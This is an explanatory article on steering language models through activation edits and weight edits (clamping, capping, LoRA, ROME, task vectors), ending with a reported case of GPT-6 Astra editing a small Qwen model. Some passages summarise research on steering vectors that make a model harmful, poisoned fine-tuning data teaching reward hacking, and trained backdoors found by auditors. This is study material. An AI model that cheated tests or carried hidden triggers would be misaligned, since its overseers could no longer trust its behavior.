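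Clamping requires a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of many feature directions, with only a few active at a time. The edit holds one feature's value f at a chosen level. (The table assumes that f is the projection, but an autoencoder computes f with its own weights.) Bricken and colleagues showed in 2023 that clamping could steer a model, and Templeton and colleagues demonstrated it on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026). Training the autoencoder is difficult, and it may not have a feature for the behavior the engineer cares about.

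Capping changes an activation only if its projection onto a chosen direction leaves the normal range. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), the direction is a model's average activation when it answers as its usual assistant self, minus its average when it plays roles such as a hermit or a ghost. Despite the name, the cap is a minimum that stops the model from drifting too far from the assistant. The researchers measured projections over 912,000 responses and set the minimum at the 25th percentile, which is about where the ordinary assistant's average falls. They had to cap several neighboring layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings covered 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They developed the method partly as a defense against adversarial prompts.

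An engineer can also train the edit itself. ReFT (representation fine-tuning) keeps the model's weights frozen and uses gradient descent to learn a change to the activations. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, describe that change as a low-rank linear function of h. Their own version is

h' = h + W₂φ(W₁h)

where W₁ compresses the stream to a few numbers, W₂ expands them back to full length, and φ is either a simple nonlinear function or nothing at all. With a single number in the middle, and no φ, this becomes the last row of the table: a decides how hard to push, and b is the direction of the push. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, use an edit of this form to stop a small Qwen model from repeating itself in math problems. They build the direction from examples with and without repetition,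 and train a "sensing vector" that sets the strength from the current activation.

Making the edit depend on the input helps because tokens start at different values. Plain addition moves the token at 3 up to 8, although it may already have been frank enough. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared fixed addition with an edit that moves each activation to a target projection. As the coefficient rose, fixed addition moved activations further from the target, to a distance of about 50 for honesty and 100 for compassion. With the targeted edit, the distance stayed near zero for compassion and reached only about 15 for honesty, and the text was more coherent.

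More flexible edits can need more data, though. In a toy classification task, *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* found that a vector that varied linearly with the activation outperformed a fixed one when the task required a complicated change. On easy tasks, the varying vector needed more data to match the fixed one.

### Choosing a layer and a site

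Panickssery and colleagues tested their vectors at every layer of two Llama 2 chat models. The vectors had the most effect at layer 13 and its neighbors in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one. Early layers may do worse because a difference of averages captures little when the activations for two behaviors overlap. In the smaller model, refusals and non-refusals were mixed together at layer 9 and clearly separated at layer 10.

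Edits at late layers can have less effect. When the researchers took a vector from layer 13 and added it at other layers, it worked at many of them, and at some earlier layers it worked better than at layer 13. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model may already have used the relevant information by then. However, they used the same multiplier at every layer, although the residual stream grows in magnitude as it passes through the network. Some layers might have given better results with a different multiplier.

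Scaling the vector to the size of the stream does not fully solve this. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the stream's length in a 2-billion-parameter model was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. Because the push scaled with the stream, the same coefficients produced a push about 2.5 times as large at layer 24, and the text became incoherent. That layer was 92 percent of the way through the model, so few layers remained to absorb the change.

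Within a layer, an engineer can add the vector before the MLP, to the MLP's output, or to the whole residual stream after the block has finished. A vector added before the MLP has to pass through its neurons. In the notation used earlier for the MLP, neuron u outputs g(pᵤ · h)wᵤ, so adding a small vector v to its input changes the MLP's output by approximately

Σ g′(pᵤ · h)(pᵤ · v)wᵤ

where g′ is the slope of g. A neuron passes the push along only if its pattern pᵤ overlaps with v and it is at a point where g is not flat. If few neurons meet both conditions, most of the push disappears. A vector added after the MLP skips all of this.

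Llama and Gemma models respond very differently to a steering vector added before the MLP. The test used Winogrande, a task in which a model works out which of two people a sentence refers to. It used an ideal steering vector, the exact difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's at the same site. In the Llama model, adding this vector before the MLP moved the output toward the fine-tuned model's at many layers, most of all the middle ones. In the Gemma model, it had almost no effect after the first layer. Adding the vector after the MLP made Gemma steerable, including at the tokens that gave the answer.

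The activation function g does not by itself explain the difference between Llama and Gemma. Llama uses SiLU and Gemma uses GELU, which flattens out more sharply, but the slope terms that scale the push are about the same size in both models. Something inside Gemma's MLP blocks the signal, and nobody has yet identified it.

Adila and colleagues argue for adding the vector after the whole block. In the Llama model they measured, the MLP's output was only 40 to 70 percent of the size of the block's output, so an edit to the MLP alone misses much of what attention and the existing stream contribute. Their trained edits at this site came within one percentage point of full fine-tuning on average. They edited every layer at once, so it is hard to say how much of that success came from where they added the vector.

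### How much to add

A small increase in α can take an edit from having almost no effect to ruining the text. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers added vectors meant to make Qwen3.5-27B harmful. At a strength of 1, all 313 answers were coherent and only one was harmful. At 3, 63 answers were coherent, and at 5, four were. The text may have broken down so fast partly because the vectors were added to the first 16 layers at once, where their effects may have accumulated.

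Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out mathematically why the effect of steering can rise and then fall. In their simplified model, adding αv raises the score of each possible next token by α times a fixed gain. Suppose the chatbot is about to reply to the user who wrote that 7 × 8 is 54, and can begin with "Yes", "However" or "No". Their scores are 3, 1 and −1, and their gains from the frankness vector are 0, 1 and 2. Softmax then gives these probabilities:

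| Strength α | "Yes" | "However" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 87% |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

As α increases, the probability of "However" first rises, then falls almost to zero. A token's probability rises only while its gain is above the average gain, weighted by the current probabilities. That average increases with α and eventually exceeds the gain of every token except those with the largest gain. At α = 8 the chatbot will almost certainly say "No", and if the vector has the same effect at the next token, it will say "No" again.

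The theory also predicts that words unrelated to the target concept peak in probability at a lower strength than related words. This leaves a range of α in which the intended words are becoming more likely and the model can still produce a variety of them. The peak's location depends on the prompt, so a strength that suits one question may be too high for another. The theory treats each concept as a separate set of tokens, which poorly describes a concept like frankness, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in tests on eleven real language models.

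*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar curve for whole answers. The researchers steered a model toward various personality traits with coefficients from 1 to 20, and an automated judge scored the results. The traits were strongest at low to moderate coefficients and then weakened. Coherence and relevance fell across the whole range, approaching zero at the top. A few traits, mostly matters of formatting or style, benefited from stronger steering.

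At extreme strengths, αv is much larger than h, and the rescaling before each block leaves the later layers with a vector that points almost exactly along v, regardless of the prompt.

### Whether a direction is a concept

People who use steering vectors often talk as if a vector v were a concept, such as "frankness". This is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents high-level concepts as directions in its activations. If the hypothesis were strictly true, lengthening a vector would strengthen its concept, and adding two vectors would produce both concepts together.

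Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples to both predictions in commonly used language models. Instead of averaging differences, Hewitt trained the steering vectors by gradient descent, rewarding the responses wanted for each task and penalizing unnecessary changes to the model's output. In one experiment, a single vector steered for four tasks, including writing in a negative tone, each at a different strength. At each strength it produced the behavior for only one of the tasks, so increasing the strength changed the behavior instead of intensifying it. In another experiment, two vectors each steered for their own task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task.

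Adding v is a linear operation, but the dozens of layers that process the result are not linear, so the effects of edits don't always add up or grow steadily with α. Suppose an ordinary MLP neuron fires only when its input exceeds 1.5, and two vectors each raise that input from 0 to 1. The neuron then fires only when both vectors are added. Neurons that switch on at different strengths along one direction can also cancel each other's output, so an effect can appear at α = 2 and disappear by α = 3.

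One objection is that these vectors are artificial, because Hewitt had an optimizer find a vector with four unrelated effects in a space of thousands of dimensions. Vectors from contrasting prompts might never behave like this. Hewitt replies that an average of activations is an odd object too, that trained vectors steer better than averaged ones, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" precisely. It is reasonable to ask for that definition, although steering well is not much evidence that a vector is natural. The experiments prove that a direction can have more than one meaning, but not how often a vector made by CAA changes its meaning at another strength. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

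Other results are also evidence against a one-to-one match between directions and concepts. The LessWrong post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* describes hundreds of orthogonal vectors that each made a small Qwen model write code. The model's residual stream has only 2,048 dimensions, so if each direction were a separate concept, concepts of writing code would take up a large part of that space. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models while they either answered a questionnaire about risk-taking or performed a task that involved taking risks. Largely separate directions controlled what the models reported and what they did. An engineer who used a questionnaire to find a "risk" vector could easily have found only the direction that controls what the model reports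 about risk.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether a sparse autoencoder would break down steering vectors for 950 concepts into its features for the same concepts. It did so at most 0.4 percent of the time, no better than chance. This result is hard to interpret because the autoencoder's features, rather than the steering vectors, might be what fails to match the model's concepts. Gao also points out in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (2026) that the same vector can work on one prompt and fail on another.

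There is still good evidence that directions carry meaning. Steering works, often with a vector computed from a few hundred simple questions. Linear probes, which detect a concept by measuring an activation's projection onto a direction, also work. Panickssery and colleagues compared their refusal vector with the activations at each token of an unsteered answer. The similarity was positive at "I cannot help" and negative at words about hacking into a friend's account. A vector they took from the base model also steered the chat model trained from it, so the direction was not specific to one set of weights.

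In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) built vectors for a small Qwen model using only words related to the desired behavior. The vectors worked well for simple behaviors, such as writing in capitals, but were unreliable for behaviors that are hard to sum up in a few words.

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study of the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, and in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 percent of the time. This doesn't contradict Hewitt's results, because Shone and Dunlap studied vectors that the model writes to the stream, in the amounts it normally writes, while Hewitt searched for vectors that nobody had reason to think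 the model ever produces.

A direction's meaning is therefore most trustworthy near the activations the model produces on its own, which favors edits such as capping that keep activations within their usual range. The meaning may be inexact even there, since *The Assistant Axis* calls the assumption that the assistant persona is a single linear direction "likely flawed". If a vector makes the chatbot franker at α = 1, the engineer still has to test it at α = 2, and again after adding a second vector for politeness.

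## How a weight edit works

To make the sycophantic chatbot more frank by fine-tuning, an engineer collects conversations with frank replies and trains the model to predict those replies. Suppose that in one conversation a user writes that 7 × 8 is 54, and the reply begins with "No". Before training, the chatbot gives "No" a probability of 2 percent. The loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the reply in the data. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 3.9 at 2 percent and 0.1 at 90 percent.

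The training software then computes the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It moves every weight a small step the other way,

W → W − η ∂L/∂W

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The software repeats this with new batches of conversations, often thousands of times, and the steps add up to the total change ΔW.

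Suppose a weight matrix W turns the input x for one token into y = Wx, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to y, so y should move in the direction −δ. The gradient with respect to W is δxᵀ, and a step with learning rate η adds the rank-one matrix −ηδxᵀ to W. For a different input x′, this changes the output by −ηδ(x · x′), so the effect depends on how well x′ matches the training input x.

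Take η = 0.1, x = (2, 1) and −δ = (0, 1). The step moves the output for x by (0, 0.5). It moves the output for a similar input, (1, 1), by (0, 0.3), and leaves the output for (1, −2) unchanged. It moves the output for (−2, −1) by (0, −0.5), in the opposite direction. Training the chatbot on arithmetic therefore makes it more frank about medicine only to the extent that medical questions produce similar activations. In a real fine-tune, every layer changes at once and the usual optimizers rescale the step for each weight, so nobody can predict the result from a single dot product.

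The step also shrinks as the model's error shrinks. As the probability of "No" approaches 100 percent, δ approaches zero and that conversation stops changing the weights. A fixed steering vector is added at the same strength no matter how likely "No" already is.

### What the training data leave open

The loss counts only the replies in the training data. If every conversation is about arithmetic, a model that corrects only arithmetic mistakes and a model that corrects every kind of mistake can have the same loss. Which one the engineer gets depends on the starting weights, the training method and whatever else is in the data.

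Adding clean examples to harmful fine-tuning data can make a model behave worse. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open-weight model on examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant cheats to pass a test. Each example came with a prompt saying the only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time, about as often as before training. The researchers then mixed in clean examples with an ordinary assistant prompt, until the cheating examples made up only 20 percent of the data. The rate rose to 16 percent under the grading-script prompt and did not change under the ordinary prompt.

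Clarke and colleagues propose a simple regression model to explain this. In the undiluted data, the cheating always appears with both the task and the special prompt, and training tends to tie it to the task. Adding clean examples, which are similar but contain no cheating, makes the prompt the better predictor of cheating. An engineer who tested only the cheating examples would have found them nearly harmless.

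### LoRA

Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix adjusts 16,777,216 weights. LoRA leaves W as it is and learns a change of the form

ΔW = BA

where A has r rows of 4,096 numbers and B has r columns of 4,096 numbers. The rank r is small. At r = 8, the two matrices contain 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than W.

Multiplying an input x by A gives eight numbers, each measuring how well x matches one row of A. Multiplying those numbers by B adds up B's eight columns, each weighted by its number. The whole change is a sum of eight rank-one updates, so it can push the layer's output in at most eight independent directions. B usually starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

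LoRA saves more memory than the size of A and B alone suggests. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that a common optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, one of the gradient and one of its square. With LoRA, it needs them only for A and B. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reports that the method trains 10,000 times fewer numbers than full fine-tuning on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and uses a third of the GPU memory. On the four models tested, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better. Once training ends, an engineer can add BA to W, and the model then runs no slower than the original.

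LoRA limits the form of the weight change but still finds it by gradient descent on the same loss as full fine-tuning. Training a LoRA only on arithmetic constrains the chatbot's answers to medical questions no more than full fine-tuning on the same data would.

### Writing one fact into a layer

Researchers can calculate the weight change needed to edit a single fact almost directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which can make a model output that Seattle's Space Needle is in Paris.

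Meng and colleagues began with activation edits to find out where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They ran the model on a sentence about the Space Needle, then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the name. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one activation to its original value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6, so they chose to edit an MLP in the middle of the network.

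The patterns pᵤ form the first of an MLP's two weight matrices, and the output vectors wᵤ form the second. Meng and colleagues treat the list of neuron activations as a key k, and the output v = Wk as the value that the second matrix W returns for it. (These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.) Let the columns of K be the keys that ordinary text produces and the columns of V their values, so that WK ≈ V. To store a new value v* under the key k*, ROME looks for a matrix Ŵ that gets the new pair exactly right and disturbs the other pairs as little as possible:

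minimize ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk* = v*

At the constrained minimum, (ŴK − V)Kᵀ = Λk*ᵀ for some vector Λ. The method assumes that the original W already minimizes the error without the constraint, so (WK − V)Kᵀ = 0. Subtracting one equation from the other and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, which gives

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The constraint then determines Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*), which is the new value minus the old one, divided by a scalar.

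The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text, reduces the edit's effect on keys that are common in ordinary text. Suppose keys have two entries and C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, meaning that ordinary text uses the first entry much more. For k* = (1, 1), C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 1). If the new value is 5 units from the old one, the update shifts the output for k* by 5 units, for the common key (1, 0) by 1 and for the rarer key (0, 1) by 4. An update that ignored C would shift the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 2.5 units each.

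To apply the formula to the Space Needle, ROME first computes the key. It runs the model on 50 random openings of two to ten tokens, each followed by the name, and averages the neuron activations at the name's last token. It then uses gradient descent to search for the value, a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when substituted for the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the originals, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. ROME changes no weights until the last step, when it adds the rank-one matrix to W.

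Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 10,000 factual statements. The edited models gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time, but ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6 percent, so this is an easy test. On a harder set of false statements, ROME's edits carried over to new wordings and did not change answers about other subjects. The other methods tested achieved only one of these two results.

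### Where direct editing fails

ROME changes one fact at a time and in one direction only, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. The key in the formula comes from the name "Space Needle". A question about Seattle's landmarks doesn't contain that name, so it barely triggers the update, and the model may still list the tower. Facts that follow from the edited one are also likely to stay the same, because the search for v* covers only prompts about the tower's location, not, for example, the currency a visitor would need for a ticket.

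*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier tests of model editing, which found that edits can conflict with the model's other knowledge or distort it, and are often inconsistent across contexts.

The side effects of weight edits accumulate when a model is edited many times in a row. A second edit with key k₂ shifts the output for the first key k₁ by Λ₂(C⁻¹k₂)ᵀk₁, which is generally not zero. It also slightly shifts the outputs for ordinary text. One such shift may be harmless, but after enough edits the model loses both earlier edits and unrelated knowledge.

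ROME's success in editing a fact also doesn't prove that the model stored that fact in the edited layer. Meng and colleagues themselves conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store it. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel, so editing that neuron could affect both. This is less of a problem for ROME than for a single-neuron edit because ROME's update can change the output vectors of all the neurons in a layer, but it still assumes that editing one layer is enough.

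Researchers still use ROME, though mostly on old and small models. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied it to moral judgments in GPT-2 XL (2019), with a smaller experiment on Llama 2 7B. It took the key from the last token of a phrase describing an action, and used the software's default layer instead of searching for the right one. Other work treats direct edits as possible tampering. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form of the update can reveal which layer someone edited, and the altered matrix can reveal what kind of fact they changed. ROME has a more basic drawback for an engineer who wants to make a sycophantic chatbot franker, because frankness has no subject name to serve as a key.

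### Adding and subtracting fine-tunes

Task vectors work on whole behaviors. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a model on a task and subtract the original weights from the new ones:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Here θ is the list of all the model's weights. They then build an edited model, θ + λτ, where λ sets the strength. At λ = 1 this is simply the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ pushes the weights the opposite way. (Da Silva and colleagues also test something they call task vectors, but theirs are activations.)

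To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on highly toxic internet comments, which made it more toxic, and then subtracted the resulting vector of weight changes from the original model. They scored 1,000 outputs from each version for toxicity. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text; perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting words.

| Version of the model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
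|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to raise the loss on toxic comments | 0% | over 10 billion |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtraction removed more toxicity than fine-tuning on good examples and damaged the model less. This supports the argument from the 2023 forum exchange that one could train a dishonest copy of a model and subtract the resulting change in weights. But the model was small even for its time, and dishonesty is harder to score than toxicity, which a classifier can detect mainly from the wording.

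Adding task vectors combines skills. In tests on eight image-classification tasks, a model edited with the sum of two vectors kept on average 98.9 percent of the accuracy of two specialized models, and a model edited with the sum of all eight kept 91.2 percent. Vectors for different tasks were close to orthogonal, which may explain why they interfered so little. Vectors for similar tasks, such as two that involve reading digits, overlapped most. Interference remains a problem, and *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) concludes that current ways of combining vectors have not realized the method's full potential.

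Ilharco and colleagues also combined vectors by analogy. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without any labeled Yelp data, they took the vector for Amazon sentiment, added one from training on raw Yelp text, and subtracted one from training on raw Amazon text. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 88.6 to 89.9 percent, compared with 91.1 percent with labeled Yelp data. The largest model gained only 0.1 points.

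All this arithmetic assumes that reversing a weight change roughly reverses its effects, and that the effects of two changes roughly add. As with steering vectors, these assumptions have to be tested at each strength, and the tests now usually control for lost ability. For example, *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) subtracts as much of a vector as it can while the model keeps 95 percent of its performance on a control task.

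### What training changes inside the model

A weight edit can change an MLP neuron's pattern pᵤ, which affects when it fires, or its output vector wᵤ, which affects what it adds to the residual stream. *H-Neurons* (2025) measures each change by the angle between the neuron's weights before and after a model becomes a chat model. A neuron can also behave differently when its own weights are unchanged, because edits to earlier layers change the residual stream it receives. *TuCo* (2025) separates the effect of a layer's own edits from the effect of its changed input by giving the original layer and the fine-tuned layer the same stream and subtracting one output from the other.

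The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its importance. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) tests importance by keeping some of the changes from a fine-tune and undoing the rest. In every setting tested on a model that matches images with text, keeping only the changes to attention's value and output matrices worked better than keeping ten random selections of the same size.

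How far a weight edit could spread depends partly on whether fine-tuning builds new mechanisms or reuses existing ones. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a set of fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base version. Neurons make this comparison easy because they exist before and after training, whereas learned features, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes, take extra computation to apply throughout training. Researchers had trained known flaws into the models. Some had backdoors, which are behaviors that a trigger sets off. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it.

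Shone and Dunlap looked for the neurons behind each trained behavior and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had acquired in pretraining. They call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds one fixed vector whenever its context appears. If the same holds for the chatbot, it already has neurons that push toward frank answers, and a fine-tune could work largely by changing how strongly they fire and in which conversations. An auditor can also interpret these functions because they are familiar. In their tests, examining neurons helped auditors find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

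*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) also found only small differences in neuron activation patterns after training three model families on specialized material. Even training a model to reason at length seems to leave most of its neurons with similar roles. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), an automated judge sorted neurons by what they respond to, and the proportions in each category were much the same before and after this training. The researchers also trained small add-on networks to capture what had changed, and the judge classed about 8 percent of the features in them as specific to reasoning. Those features may be new, although the researchers call the judge an imperfect proxy.

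*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion, that fine-tuning largely replaces the circuit for a task while keeping it in the same layers. It compared the 200 neurons most involved in a task in a base model with the 200 most involved in the version trained to follow instructions. For naming capital cities, the two lists shared 29 neurons in a small Llama model and 58 in a small Qwen model. For matching verbs to their subjects, they shared 39 in the Llama model and 24 in the Qwen model.

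The two findings conflict less than they seem to. When many neurons contribute about equally, a slight shift in their contributions can change much of the top-200 list. A neuron that joins the list may also be performing the same function as before, but for a different task. The overlap counts show that training changes which neurons matter most, but not that the added neurons learned a new function.

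Backdoors show that gradient descent can create a new link when the training data require one. A base model would not normally misbehave in response to one particular phrase, so training has to link the phrase to the misbehavior, even if the neurons for both already exist. In the rat experiments, by contrast, strengthening synapses restored a fear the animals had already learned but could not create one in untrained rats.

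The effects of narrow training can also be easy to spot. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gave an AI agent the differences between a model's activations before and after a narrow fine-tune, and the agent could work out what the training had been for. The agent did about as well in five cases where the researchers instead compared the fine-tuned chat model with the base model, so that the differences also included the effects of training the model as a chatbot.

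## When an activation edit and a weight edit are the same operation

An engineer can sometimes write an activation edit into a model's weights and get exactly the same outputs as applying the edit at run time. The two versions then generalize equally well and fail on the same adversarial prompts. They can differ only in who can remove the edit and in how further training affects them. Whether the outputs match exactly depends on what the activation edit does and which tokens it applies to.

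Suppose an engineer has found a direction in a chatbot's residual stream, and moving the activations along it makes the chatbot's prose more formal.

### A constant vector and a bias

Many neural network layers compute y = Wx + b, where b is the bias, a stored vector that the layer adds whatever the input. Adding a steering vector αv to the output gives

(Wx + b) + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

so replacing b with b + αv in the weight file has the same effect. To steer the stream after layer 14 toward formality, the engineer can change the bias of the last matrix in that layer, which turns neuron activations into the MLP's output.

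Adding a vector to the activations is the same as adding it to a bias only if the software adds it at every token. Panickssery and colleagues add theirs only after the user's prompt. A bias also acts on the prompt, changing its keys and values, which then affect the reply. Storing the vector in a bias also fixes its strength, so an operator who wants more formality for one customer than for another has to store two models.

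Some models, such as the small open-weight Qwen3.5-0.8B, have no biases to change. An engineer can still imitate a bias with an activation that hardly varies. If one entry of x is always close to some value μ, adding v/μ to the column of W that multiplies this entry adds roughly v to Wx at every token. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found such entries in Qwen3.5-0.8B. One in layer 2 had a mean of −2.688 and a standard deviation of 0.067, so a vector written through it would vary in length by only about 2.5 percent. For a typical entry in the same layer, the standard deviation was more than six times the mean.

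### Projecting out a direction

Let d be a unit vector for formality. Projecting d out of a layer's output y leaves y − (d·y)d, which is (I − ddᵀ)y. If y = Wx, then

(I − ddᵀ)(Wx) = [(I − ddᵀ)W]x

and the engineer can replace W with (I − ddᵀ)W.

Editing one matrix removes only what that matrix writes along d. To keep formality out of the stream throughout the model, the engineer has to edit everything that writes to it, which means the embedding table and the attention and MLP output matrices in every layer. A 32-layer model has 65 such matrices, plus any biases these layers add. The stream then has no component along d, because it is a sum of vectors that have none. The matrices that read from the stream, such as those for queries, keys and values, can stay as they are, because they receive the same input as they would if the software projected d out after every addition.

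The two edits can differ for a few reasons. Some models reuse the embedding table as the unembedding matrix, so the engineer needs to edit a separate copy. Others rescale each block's output with learned factors before adding it to the stream, which can bring back a component along d. If the software projects d out at a single layer, editing the matrices before that layer is not equivalent, because it also changes the inputs to the earlier layers.

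### A rank-one update

Adding the matrix vuᵀ to W gives

(W + vuᵀ)x = Wx + (u·x)v

The strength of the push depends on how well the input matches u, as it does with a single step of gradient descent. For example, let W be the identity, v = (0, 1) and u = (1, 0). Suppose the first number is positive when the user is writing to an employer and negative when writing to a friend, and the second is the formality of the chatbot's draft.

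| Input x | Constant shift, x + v | Rank-one update, x + (u·x)v |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), a letter to an employer | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (−1, 2), a message to a friend | (−1, 3) | (−1, 1) |

The constant shift makes both drafts more formal, while the rank-one update makes the letter more formal and the message more casual. The two edits have the same effect whenever u·x = 1, so an engineer who tested only letters to employers could not tell them apart.

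An activation edit can still reproduce the rank-one update exactly if the software reads x and adds (u·x)v to the layer's output. It can reproduce any other weight change ΔW by adding ΔWx to the output at each token, as long as the software can read the edited layer's input. But a fixed change to W can't reproduce every activation edit, because it can't start acting at the moment an operator decides to switch it on.

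Projection is also a rank-one update, with v = −d and u = Wᵀd, because (I − ddᵀ)W = W − d(Wᵀd)ᵀ.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

These identities help with a dispute that began in November 2026. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved Qwen3.5-0.8B at math by editing its weights without gradient descent. The small model tends to repeat the same few lines of reasoning until it runs out of tokens. Astra changed 0.016 percent of the weights, and accuracy on the 500 math problems in MATH-500 rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93 to 33 percent, and that accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 21 to 62 percent.

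Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the procedure. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. As in CAA, it took the difference between Qwen's average activations for the two kinds of text at one layer. Scaled to length one and pointing toward looping, this is the loop direction d. Astra then edited the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. If wⱼ is the vector that neuron j adds to the stream when it fires, the edit is

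wⱼ → wⱼ − α(d·wⱼ)d

At α = 1 this projects d out of the neuron's output. Astra tried several versions on practice problems, where the unedited model scored about 9 percent:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| All neurons, α = 1 | 33% |
| All neurons, α = 2 | 43% |
| All neurons, α = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction instead of d | 12.5% |
| 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

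Astra settled on α = 6, applied to the 64 neurons in each layer that wrote the most along d during loops. The edit multiplies each neuron's component along d by 1 − 6 = −5, so a neuron that pushed toward looping by 0.1 now pushes away from it by 0.5.

If nⱼ is the activation of neuron j, the edit to each layer adds

−6 [Σ nⱼ(d·wⱼ)] d

to the stream at every token, with the sum running over the 64 neurons. This is a rank-one update: the direction never changes, and the strength is a linear function of the activations. Wang and colleagues showed on these grounds that Astra's edit is a special case of input-dependent steering. It even has a closed-loop character, like the light pulses that followed a mouse's own brain waves. Syed found that the 64 neurons wrote roughly 40 to 56 percent more along d when Qwen was looping than when it was on the way to finishing, so the edit pushes hardest when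 the model most needs it.

### Weight editing or steering?

Takehi and colleagues present the result as a sign that language models can "natively" read and write neural network weights, and predict that models will soon optimize weights by reasoning about them. Franzen reports that Takehi compared raw weights to code that a model could debug and patch. The Qwen edit was one of eight experiments, and in some of the others Astra had no tools. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) considers several of the experiments solid. In one of these, a program that controlled a simulated car failed all 256 attempts at a jump, then succeeded in all 1,024 attempts after Astra rewrote 3.5 percent of its weights.

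The researchers released complete logs and said the Qwen edit removed an obstacle without adding mathematical ability. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, accuracy went from 6.8 to at most 7.7 percent.

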